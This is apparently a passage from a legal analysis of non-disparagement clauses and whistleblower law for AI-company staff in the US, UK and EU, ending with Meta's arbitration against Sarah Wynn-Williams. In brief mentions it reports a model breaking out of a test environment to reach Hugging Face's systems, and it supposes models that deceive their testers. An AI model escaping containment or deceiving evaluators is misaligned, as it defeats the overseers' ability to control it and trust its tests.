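If the engineer already owns the 3,000 vested shares outright, a company that offers only to let the engineer keep them has given no consideration for a non-disparagement clause, and a court should refuse to enforce the clause. The company's best reply is that the engineer never owned the shares outright. The equity plan the engineer accepted on joining may let leavers keep vested shares only if they sign a release, in which case the company could say it was applying the original bargain. This argument works better for the release than for a non-disparagement clause that the plan never mentioned. A plan could avoid this problem by requiring a release "in a form acceptable to the company", but courts usually expect a party with that much discretion to use it in good faith, so the engineer could still object to an unexpected ban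 on criticism.

A company can also fix the problem easily. Courts rarely ask whether the two sides of a bargain are worth the same, so an extra $1,000 or the company's own promise not to disparage the engineer would probably be enough. OpenAI therefore had the best chance of enforcing the mutual agreements, which it exempted from its 2024 release.

The engineer might argue duress, because the company threatened to keep the engineer's property, or unconscionability, meaning that the terms were grossly one-sided and the engineer had no real chance to negotiate. Judges are cautious about both arguments, especially when the person who signed was well paid and had time to see a lawyer.

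The result may depend on which state's law applies. Many technology companies incorporate in Delaware and choose its law for their equity documents. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), Delaware's Supreme Court let a partnership withhold money from former partners who had joined competitors. The court did not ask whether the restriction was reasonable, because the partners remained free to compete and lost only a payment by competing. Later that year it applied the same reasoning to a corporation's stock awards. Neither case concerned criticism, but a company could argue that the engineer is also free to criticise it and loses only a benefit.

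This argument is weaker in California. Section 925 of the state's Labor Code generally lets people who live and work there reject another state's law if their employer imposed it as a condition of employment and they had no lawyer negotiating for them. It is less clear that this protection would extend to the documents of a separate holding company, such as the one that held OpenAI's units.

### Does California wage law cover vested equity?

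Section 206.5 of the California Labor Code forbids an employer to require a release of wages due unless it has paid those wages, and makes any such release void. If vested equity counts as wages, a company that tells a departing employee to sign a general release or lose their vested units is probably breaking this rule.

Courts have not settled whether equity counts as wages. The code defines wages broadly, as payment for labour however the employer calculates it, and California courts have included bonuses and profit-sharing. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), an employee who had taken part of his pay in restricted stock lost it by resigning before it vested. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because he had not yet earned the stock. That reasoning should help people whose equity has vested, unless signing the exit papers is a condition of earning it.

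In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), however, a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under a neighbouring section of the code, and allowed IBM to pursue a former employee who had cashed in options and joined a competitor. An option is only a right to buy shares, so vested shares or profit units look more like wages. No published decision appears to settle whether units like OpenAI's are wages.

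An employee who wins this argument might still not be free to speak. Section 206.5 voids the release of wage claims, but a court would then have to decide whether the non-disparagement clause in the same document is also void.

### Reports to the securities regulator

Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC has penalised companies for the wording of their agreements alone, so a departing employee does not need to show that the company threatened them.

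The rule protects only communications with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. It does not protect a letter to a newspaper or to Congress, and it covers a safety problem only if the company may have misled investors. An AI company could plausibly do that. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the SEC brought charges, since settled, against two investment advisers for overstating their use of AI. A developer that raised money by describing safety tests it had not run could face similar charges.

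Employees also have to complain to the right body. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives people who report securities violations strong remedies against retaliation, including double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that these remedies cover only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only a manager does not qualify.

### Section 7 and the McLaren Macomb decision

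Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act covers ordinary workplace complaints. It gives non-supervisory employees, with or without a union, the right to discuss their pay and working conditions and to act together to improve them. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) lists safety, harassment and discrimination among the conditions Section 7 covers.

In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, applied section 7 to severance agreements. McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, had furloughed staff during the pandemic and offered them severance if they signed an agreement. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality Provisions Violate Employee NLRA Rights*, the confidentiality clause barred them from discussing the terms with anyone, which would include the NLRB, and the non-disparagement clause had no time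 limit. The Board held that offering these employees such an agreement was unlawful, whether or not they signed.

The Sixth Circuit's *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* recounts that an administrative judge had first found the hospital's clauses lawful under a more lenient test, because the agreements were voluntary, went only to departing workers and "did not impact their previously accrued benefits". A company that threatens vested equity would struggle to meet that last condition, so its clauses might be unlawful even under the older test. The appeals court upheld the Board's order against the hospital in 2024 without deciding whether the Board was right to change the test.

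The McLaren rule still applied at the start of December 2026, but it may not last long. In February 2025 the NLRB's acting general counsel, its chief prosecutor, withdrew his predecessor's guidance on the decision. In April 2026 the Board applied the rule again in a case about Prime Communications, a telecoms retailer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026) describes the company's clause as expressly meant to be "as broad as possible". Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* explains that the Board kept the rule only because it lacked the three votes traditionally needed to overturn a precedent.

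Republicans gained a third seat on the Board in August. That month Crystal Carey, the current general counsel, issued a memorandum listing precedents she wanted to change. National Law Review's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* reports that she has asked the Board to use a pending case involving Valley Radiology to overrule *McLaren Macomb*. She would void a severance agreement only if it explicitly waived rights under the Act, according to Mondaq's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Further Guidance On Employer-Friendly Priorities*. Most non-disparagement clauses would be allowed under that test because few mention the Act.

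Carey, the general counsel, can weaken the rule without the Board by declining to prosecute violations. An employee cannot take a section 7 complaint to court alone and depends on her to prosecute it. Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) describes her discretion to decline as unreviewable. A company that broke the rule in December 2026 therefore ran less risk than the text of the decision suggests.

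Section 7 would be an uncertain basis for AI safety warnings even if McLaren survived, because the only safety it clearly covers is that of workers. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, who, during a labour dispute, had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's broadcasts without mentioning the dispute. An AI employee's warning that the tests are poor likewise has no connection to working conditions unless the employee adds, for example, that overwork is causing the testing team to miss things.

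### Harassment and other unlawful acts

Congress has directly restricted non-disparagement clauses in only a few areas. The Speak Out Act, which took effect on 7 December 2022, makes non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses unenforceable in disputes over sexual harassment or sexual assault if the person signed them before the dispute arose. It does not cover settlements signed afterwards or disputes over how a company tests its models.

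The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard customer contracts that forbid reviews or performance assessments, but it excludes employment contracts. Someone who tests a chatbot under its ordinary terms of service might be able to use the Act to challenge a ban on publishing the results. A university that negotiates its own licence probably could not, because the Act protects individuals who had no meaningful chance to negotiate.

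California's Silenced No More Act has a much wider reach. Since 1 January 2022 it has forbidden separation agreements that stop people from disclosing harassment, discrimination or any other workplace conduct they have reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. An agreement that bars a departing employee from criticising workplace conditions must state that it does not prevent such disclosures. The Act covers managers and does not limit who may hear the disclosures, so a worker can go to a newspaper.

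The Act requires employers to tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer and to give them at least five business days to do so. A seven-day deadline, like the one OpenAI set, just meets this minimum in a week without public holidays. The separation rules do not apply to settlements of claims that the employee has already filed, including through the company's own complaints process.

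The Act applies only to conduct that is "unlawful", or that an AI employee reasonably believes is unlawful. The conduct must also have happened "in the workplace", which companies can dispute for something like a misleading investor presentation.

### State laws on AI risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to make contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting danger, or to retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion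 in damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not to journalists. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations to the government or a superior.

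*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The narrow scope has a reasonable purpose, since a company must trust its staff with dangerous technical details, and a state attorney general can investigate a warning without publishing those details. It is less clear why protection should depend on the employee's job description.

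New York's general whistleblower law has a lower threshold. It protects employees, including former ones, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, treat it as the exception among state laws, most of which protect only reports of legal violations. It covers reports to a supervisor or a public body, but not to the press. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, has opened a confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*). The portal does not alter any contract they have signed.

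Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027, when the whistleblower duties in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act begin, a year before the duty to commission safety audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026. It is modelled largely on the California and New York AI laws and creates confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

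Other states considered whistleblower bills in 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) proposed protections for whistleblowers working on frontier models. A California bill, AB 2021, would pay people who report breaches of privacy law between 15% and 33% of the resulting fines. They would need their own lawyer to qualify for the money, according to Mondaq's *CalPrivacy Supports Bill Providing First-Of-Its-Kind Incentives And Protections For Privacy Whistleblowers*.

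### The federal whistleblower bill

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. His office says severance agreements and NDAs deter people who want to go to the government, and its *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that back the bill.

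The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the danger exists. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to California's threshold because AI risks are uncertain and many are not yet illegal. They point out that government employees have had the same standard for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

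As an example, they use an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They find it unclear whether present law would have protected an employee who warned the government of the risk beforehand. SB 53 might not have, since the employee would have needed grounds to expect 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill probably would have protected the employee.

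Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided the complaint within 180 days. The remedies would include getting the job back and double back pay. The bill also covers the terms of "post-employment", which would help someone whose former employer threatened their equity after they made a report. No contract could waive these rights.

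The bill protects reports to recipients including regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and the employee's own superiors, but, like California's law, it does not protect reports to the press. It would stop a non-disparagement clause from blocking a report to Congress, but companies could still ask every departing employee to sign a broad one, and people who had not heard of the law might believe that it barred such reports. The ban on retaliation covers only people who have provided information or helped with an investigation, so an employee who lost vested equity just for refusing to sign might have no claim under it.

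The bill has not passed. Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley then tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent in late September, and Legal 500 still listed it as pending on 5 November. If the Act has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, which need not hurt the Act, since several of its original sponsors are Democrats.

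A wider federal bill could affect the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined whistleblower protections with a three-year restriction on state legislation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which defines catastrophic risk much as California does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws. A federal law that also overrode stronger state laws could leave some employees with less protection than they have now.

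### Three people who want to speak

Suppose a company told investors that every model passes a set of safety tests before release, and an engineer learns that it twice skipped them. The engineer has signed a lifetime non-disparagement clause with no carve-out and writes to the SEC. Rule 21F-17 forbids the company to enforce the clause against that letter, or to threaten to, and the engineer can seek remedies under Dodd-Frank if the company retaliates. The rule doesn't cover a copy sent to a newspaper. In California, the engineer could invoke the Silenced No More Act for that copy, because misleading investors is unlawful, but would have to answer the objection about "the workplace".

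The manager in the next case ran the team that tests the models. The company made him redundant and, in exchange for a general release and a non-disparagement clause, paid him $40,000 more than it owed him. The payment is good consideration, so the contract argument that might free the holder of vested equity does not help him. Section 7 does not help him either, because it does not cover supervisors. NLRB guidance had extended the McLaren rule to supervisors in certain circumstances, as Mondaq's *Cementing Directional Shift* notes, but that guidance has been withdrawn.

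If he is 40 or older, federal law requires the company to give him at least 21 days to consider waiving any age discrimination claim. A shorter deadline would void that waiver but not the ban on criticising the company. He can still report securities violations to the SEC and, in California, disclose conduct that he reasonably believes is unlawful. He cannot safely tell a reporter that the testing team was too small. One of the testers he supervised probably could, as long as McLaren remains good law, because a complaint about staffing concerns working conditions.

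A safety researcher at the same company also signed when she left. She wants to tell a newspaper that the company's tests are legal but too weak to catch a model that deceives its testers. Her complaint is about the product, not a securities violation, harassment or any other unlawful act, so she is in much the same position as the technicians in Charlotte. SB 53, New York's whistleblower law and the federal bill might each protect her if she took the warning to a government official and could show the danger each one requires, but none of them protects her if she takes it to the newspaper.

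That leaves her with contract law. If the company gave her nothing except equity she had already earned, she has a respectable argument that the clause never bound her. If it paid her severance, she would have to persuade a judge that enforcing the clause would be against public policy. Courts can refuse on that ground to enforce a contract that seriously harms the public, but they are most willing to do so for people who have reported crimes or other violations of the law, and she has none to report.

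She would be in a stronger position if the company had broken its own published rules. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If she says the company skipped a test its framework requires, she is alleging a breach of the law, and in California she could argue that the Silenced No More Act lets her do so in a newspaper. The company can still hold her to her promise not to say that the framework requires the wrong tests, because requiring the wrong tests is lawful.

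## When does British and European law void these clauses?

A safety researcher who wants to tell a newspaper that her company's tests, though legal, are too weak would have a better case in Britain than in the United States. Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects warnings about danger to health or safety even when nobody has broken the law and, under stricter conditions, protects people who take those warnings to the press.

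### What section 43J voids

Section 43J makes any provision in an agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as" it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. It has applied since 1999 and covers settlements as well as employment contracts. Its heading mentions only confidentiality, but "any provision" is wide enough to include a non-disparagement clause.

To qualify, the worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest. Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) explains that the public-interest requirement helps separate whistleblowing from personal grievances. The worker must also reasonably believe that the information tends to show something on a statutory list: a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to anyone's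 health or safety, damage to the environment, or deliberate concealment of any of these. Sexual harassment joined the list on 6 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Discrimination and harassment changes*. The wrong need not have happened yet if it is likely to, and it can happen abroad or under another country's law.

The engineer's statement that a company released a model before finishing its safety tests is information. "The managers are careless" is an opinion, and probably wouldn't qualify unless the engineer added supporting facts.

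The word "likely" could be a problem for people who worry about improbable but severe AI disasters. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took it to mean probable or more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% would fail that test if she had to show that the catastrophe itself was likely. But the Act refers to health or safety being "endangered", and she could argue that a company endangers people by exposing them to a 5% risk. No reported case appears to settle this for AI.

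On 12 October 2026, nine days before the Google DeepMind clause became public, the government opened a consultation on whistleblowing law. According to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026), one question is whether the list is wide enough to cover AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and the law has not yet changed.

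### Telling a regulator or a newspaper

A qualifying disclosure becomes a protected one only if the worker makes it to the right listener in the right circumstances.

| Listener | What the worker needs in addition |
|---|---|
| The employer, or a lawyer giving the worker legal advice | Nothing |
| A "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other body on an official list | A reasonable belief that the matter is within that body's remit and that the information and any allegation are substantially true |
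| Anyone else, including a newspaper | A reasonable belief that it is all substantially true, no motive of personal gain, one of three circumstances described below, and a decision to disclose that was reasonable overall |
| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | The same, but without any of the three circumstances |

A worker can meet the conditions for telling a newspaper by first telling the employer or a prescribed person much the same thing. A worker who reasonably believes the employer would retaliate over such a report also meets them. If no prescribed person covers the matter, the worker can instead show a reasonable belief that the employer would probably hide or destroy the evidence.

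The tribunal then decides whether going to the press was reasonable. It considers who received the information, how serious the failure was, whether it was continuing, and what the employer had done about any earlier report. It also considers whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer.

There are sensible reasons for the stricter tests. An employer can correct a mistaken warning in private, and a regulator can investigate one without publishing it. A newspaper story may harm the company before anyone has checked the claim, and may reveal secrets unrelated to the danger. But the tests also make it hard for workers to know in advance whether the law protects them. *43J*, guidance from the British whistleblowing charity Protect, calls the section "not a magic bullet" for this reason and warns that protection is generally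 much harder to get for disclosures to the media.

Going to a regulator can be difficult too. The official list has more than 90 bodies, and an engineer has to work out which, if any, is responsible for the safety of AI models. The government is considering an AI-assisted tool to help people find the right one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026) adds that the government may also drop the "substantially true" requirement for reports to regulators, since workers may be too afraid of retaliation to report internally.

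### Applying the rule to a lifetime ban

Section 43J limits the lifetime ban in the DeepMind contracts even though the clause does not mention protected disclosures. Under the Act, former employees still count as workers, so Google could not use the clause against one who made a protected disclosure, even decades after leaving.

Section 43J voids a clause only so far as it would prevent protected disclosures, so the rest of the clause survives. Suppose an engineer bound by such a clause learns that a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses. The engineer can tell the company and, after a month without a response, can probably tell a newspaper. But section 43J would not protect an article by the same engineer calling the company's managers greedy. The section also doesn't limit how long the clause lasts.

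The law protects warnings about a dangerous product more readily than objections to lawful military work. The statutory list does not include lawful business that a worker finds immoral, which was Sofia Liguori's objection to Google's military contracts. She could argue that information tending to show a customer using Google's systems to commit war crimes qualifies, because the Act covers breaches of any country's law. She could also argue that danger to civilians abroad counts, because the Act's phrase "any individual" is not limited to colleagues or to people in Britain. But both arguments require information about what the systems do, which the statement "Google should not sell to armies" does not contain.

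Kirsch's view that current models are not robust enough for military use is closer to a warning about danger, especially if he could point to particular failures. But if he learned of those failures through classified work, revealing them might be a crime under official secrets law, and a disclosure that is a crime does not qualify for legal protection.

Employers must also not treat current employees badly for making a protected disclosure. Dismissing them for it is automatically unfair, whatever their length of service, and the usual cap on compensation does not apply. But employers have no general duty to investigate or reply to a disclosure, as Legal 500 points out. One proposal in the consultation would require private employers with at least 50 staff to take reasonable steps to assess whether a disclosure has merit.

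### New limits for harassment, discrimination and crime

From January 2027, section 202A of the Employment Rights Act 1996, added by section 24 of the Employment Rights Act 2025, will void terms that stop a worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded to it. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on the details, confirms that this includes non-disparagement clauses. Under section 202A, unlike section 43J, a worker will not have to meet extra conditions before going to a newspaper, unless the agreement falls within a planned exception.

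In late November 2026, the government brought forward the start of section 202A, which it had planned for September 2027. Khaleej Times' *UK to restrict use of NDAs to silence victims of sexual harassment* (2026), an AFP report, said the change would also void clauses in existing agreements. That appears to be wrong for section 202A. The UK government's official factsheet, *Non-Disclosure Agreements*, says the section applies only to agreements made after it begins, and VWV's *NDA Restrictions In Harassment And Discrimination Cases Will Now Take Effect* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government had confirmed this. DeepMind staff with older contracts will therefore have to rely on section 43J, which has no such limit.

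The exception would be an "excepted agreement", for workers who themselves want confidentiality. Under the proposals, the worker would need independent legal advice, would have to request the agreement in writing, and could withdraw within 14 days. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that such an agreement could cover only past incidents, so a clause signed on joining a company could not qualify. Ministers have not published draft regulations, and the prime minister has promised "no exceptions", so it is unclear whether employers will be able to use this route.

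Section 202A will rarely help with AI safety, but it could cover some warnings about biased systems. If an AI company screened its own job applicants with a model that unfairly rejected women, an employee could probably say so publicly, because the employer would be the one discriminating. The section would probably not apply if a customer used the same model on its own applicants, because the customer would be discriminating against people with no connection to the AI company.

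Agreements made since 1 October 2025 cannot stop victims and direct witnesses of crime from making certain disclosures to police, regulators and support services. The government plans to let them tell anyone, including the media, from January. Eastern Eye's *Burnham moves to curb gagging orders after Brand conviction* reports that a minister admitted the reforms would not cover freelancers, a group that could include some contractors at AI companies.

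### Funding agreements with English universities

Section 43J applies to agreements between workers and their employers, so it does not cover a company's funding agreement with a university. It also does not cover a professor's promise to give the company advance notice, since the company does not employ her. If the university wrote the notice duty into her employment contract, she could invoke section 43J. The university might argue that a 30-day delay does not prevent her from disclosing anything, but she would have a good answer if the delay made her miss a legislative hearing.

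The main duties of the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023, in force since 1 August 2025, require universities in England to take reasonably practicable steps to secure lawful free speech for their staff, students and visiting speakers. A university that promised a funder 30 days' notice of its professors' criticism would struggle to show that it had met this duty, because refusing the term was plainly practicable. The Act protects only lawful speech, but the university could hardly argue that a professor's article was unlawful because it breached a contract the university itself had signed.

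But the duty binds the university, not the company, and nothing in the Act directly voids a funder's clause. When the duties began, the government held back some of the Act's stronger provisions, including a complaints scheme run by the regulator, the Office for Students. It also held back the monitoring of overseas funding for threats to free speech, which could have covered money from American AI companies. Ministers had said they would repeal a right to sue universities that broke the duty.

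Since the same date, English universities have been banned from making secrecy agreements with staff, students or visiting speakers about complaints of sexual misconduct, harassment or bullying. This rule would not help a professor who wanted to criticise a funder's products.

Professors can still be sued for defamation, but Cox's *Defamation Risks for Universities in the Free Speech Era*, a lawyer's guide for universities, describes two limits that protect them. A company must show serious financial loss, and peer-reviewed articles on scientific matters have their own defence. Neither limit applies if the company sues for breach of a promise not to criticise it.

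### The EU directive and the AI Act

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 24 bars any policy, form or condition of employment from waiving or limiting the rights the directive creates. Article 21 protects people from liability for breaking a restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. An AI company in Paris or Berlin therefore could not use a non-disparagement clause to punish a protected report, although national law might still allow the clause to cover other criticism.

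Under EU law, workers can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They can go public if they have reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The time limit gives them more certainty than the British test of whether going public was reasonable in all the circumstances.

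The Directive has fully covered reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, as Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* and eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explain. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act the same day, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

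More safety warnings count as reports of illegality under the AI Act, because it requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The engineer's sentence about unfinished tests might describe lawful conduct in Britain but a breach in the EU. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules, so an employee could argue that it covers tests too weak to catch a deceptive model. The AI Act would add little protection for Liguori's objection, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

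The AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel that, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, is open to people with a professional connection to the providers the office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether the matter is within its powers, and give feedback within three months, or exceptionally six, which is too slow for someone worried about a release next week.

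Employees who want to stay anonymous need to pick the right form. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the office's other two channels, for general complaints and for companies that build on another firm's model, require a name.

Someone at DeepMind's London office could use the anonymous channel, but the Directive probably would not protect them from retaliation. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says the protection is for people whose contracts are under EU law. British law might offer some protection, since a breach of the AI Act is a breach of a legal obligation wherever it happens. But the AI Office is unlikely to be a prescribed person in Britain, so the employee would have to meet the same conditions as if they had told a newspaper.

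## How are these clauses enforced in practice?

The best-documented attempt by an AI company to enforce a non-disparagement clause is Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy. It began in March 2025, when she published *Careless People*, a memoir of her six years at the company, then called Facebook. *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), the lawsuit she later filed against Meta, is the fullest public account, though it gives only her side.

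### The 2017 severance agreement

Facebook dismissed Wynn-Williams on 24 August 2017, and she signed a severance agreement two weeks later. She promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products, its management or her own departure. Because the promise covered "critical" comments, she could not easily argue, as Peter van Onselen did in Australia, that fair comment was allowed. The agreement let her give good-faith opinions in later jobs, but only if they were "not disparaging".

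The clause was mutual, but her promise covered remarks to any person, while the company's covered only its internal or public statements and press releases.

Eslinger (2026), in *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, reports Meta's argument that Wynn-Williams agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout. Unlike the people who left OpenAI, she seems to have received new money for signing. She argues that she signed under duress, because she was still ill after a nearly fatal childbirth and needed to keep the company's health cover for herself and two children. She had also paid more than $329,000 of the company's business expenses herself, and says she could claim the money back only if she signed. She says the company then refused to repay about $311,000 of it.

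The two sides also disagree about why she lost her job. She alleges that her manager sexually harassed her and that the company dismissed her while she was gathering evidence for an internal investigation. The company, which had already cleared him, says it dismissed her for poor performance and "toxic behavior".

### Five days from filing to order

On 6 March 2025 Meta's lawyers wrote to the book's publishers, Macmillan and its imprint Flatiron Books, warning of a possible defamation claim and asking to see the book before publication. The lawyers did not mention the severance agreement. The next day Meta filed for arbitration against Wynn-Williams and the publishers, relying on the non-disparagement clause, so it did not have to prove that anything in the book was false. By June 2026, according to Wynn-Williams, Meta had not sued anyone for defamation.

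In arbitration, a private person chosen under a contract decides a dispute in place of a judge. Wynn-Williams's agreement sent disputes to the American Arbitration Association, which can appoint an emergency arbitrator to make temporary orders before the main arbitrator is appointed. The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on 11 March, the day the book went on sale in the United States, and ruled the next day. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes his finding that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief.

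Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing. She says Meta sent notice of it only to a disused email address from its 2017 records, then sent the order to her current address the day it was made.

Meta would have had more trouble in an American court. Judges very rarely forbid someone to speak before deciding whether the speech is unlawful, because the First Amendment nearly always rules out such orders, known as prior restraints. An arbitrator is not a public official, so the constitutional question usually arises only when one side asks a court to confirm or cancel the arbitrator's order. Courts can cancel an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds, such as when the arbitrator exceeded the powers given by the contract.

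Arbitration is also private, so the public normally cannot attend the hearings or read the filings. This can suit employees too, who may not want their medical history in a court record. Meta still published the order on its own website the day it won.

### An order against promotion

Gowen's authority came from the severance agreement, which the publishers had not signed, so he could not stop them from selling the book. He ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting it and to stop making critical comments about Meta, whether or not she believed they were true. As far as it was within her control, she also had to stop distributing the book and retract her earlier criticism. According to Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book*, Flatiron replied that the order had "no impact on Macmillan" and that it would keep promoting the book, which became a number one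 *New York Times* bestseller.

The order against promotion left the book on sale but kept its author from answering questions about it. On the day of the ruling, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the book "false and defamatory". She could not reply publicly, although Meta had promised in the same agreement not to disparage her.

The form of publication would therefore matter to the engineer who wanted to say that a company released a model before finishing its safety tests. An arbitrator could not make a newspaper withdraw the statement after printing it, but an order like Gowen's would require the engineer to delete it from a personal blog.

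The order did not define "promoting". In early 2026 Wynn-Williams spoke at several events in Britain about subjects such as AI and digital warfare, after telling the organisers she could not discuss Meta or the book. One of Meta's lawyers attended an event and took photographs. On 27 March Meta asked the main arbitrator, who had taken over the case by then, to fine her $1,500 for each alleged violation and to make her pay its legal fees and hand over her earnings from the events. Meta cited other people's conduct, such as selling the book or mentioning it at the events.

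The main arbitrator said in April that Wynn-Williams would probably violate the order by choosing to appear anywhere she knew, or should have known, that the book would be on sale and her presence would encourage sales. *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Wynn-Williams, 2026) describes her appearance on 31 May at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales. Her lawyers asked the organisers not to sell the book, and she sat through her own panel without speaking. The audience gave her a standing ovation, and newspapers covered the event widely. Meta then sought further sanctions, citing reports that sales had risen, and asked that she disclose her future public appearances.

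Meta has a reasonable point that an author can sell books at a festival without mentioning them, and an order that ignored this would be easy to evade. But the uncertainty affected more than promotion of the memoir. When Wynn-Williams sued in June, she had not felt able to accept an invitation to speak about AI at the University of Michigan.

The $1,500 fines would be for violating the order. For each violation of the severance agreement, Meta is claiming $50,000 in liquidated damages. It also wants compensatory and punitive damages and the income from any book sales it can attribute to the violations. Sixteen violations would cost her $800,000 in liquidated damages, more than the payout Meta says she accepted. It is unclear whether an arbitrator would count the book as one violation or count each critical passage separately. California courts can refuse to enforce a fixed sum that was unreasonable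 when the parties agreed to it.

### What she could tell legislators

Wynn-Williams asked Gowen to cancel the order, and he refused on 31 March 2025. In his decision he suggested that she could not have "informal discussions" with legislators in the United States or Europe, because they or their aides might repeat her allegations publicly. He did not extend this to formal testimony, and on 9 April she testified about Meta's dealings with China before a US Senate subcommittee. Meta declined to say whether it would seek sanctions for the testimony. The sanctions it requested a year later were for public events in Britain. She says she turned down invitations from the British and European parliaments.

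Treating informal discussions differently from testimony creates a practical problem, because legislators' staff usually talk to possible witnesses before a committee decides whom to call. Under an order like this one, an engineer might be free to testify about a dangerous AI model but not to tell a committee why it should hold a hearing.

She had sent a 78-page report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in April 2024, and the SEC's Rule 21F-17 prevents companies from using contracts to block such reports.

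### Where the case stands

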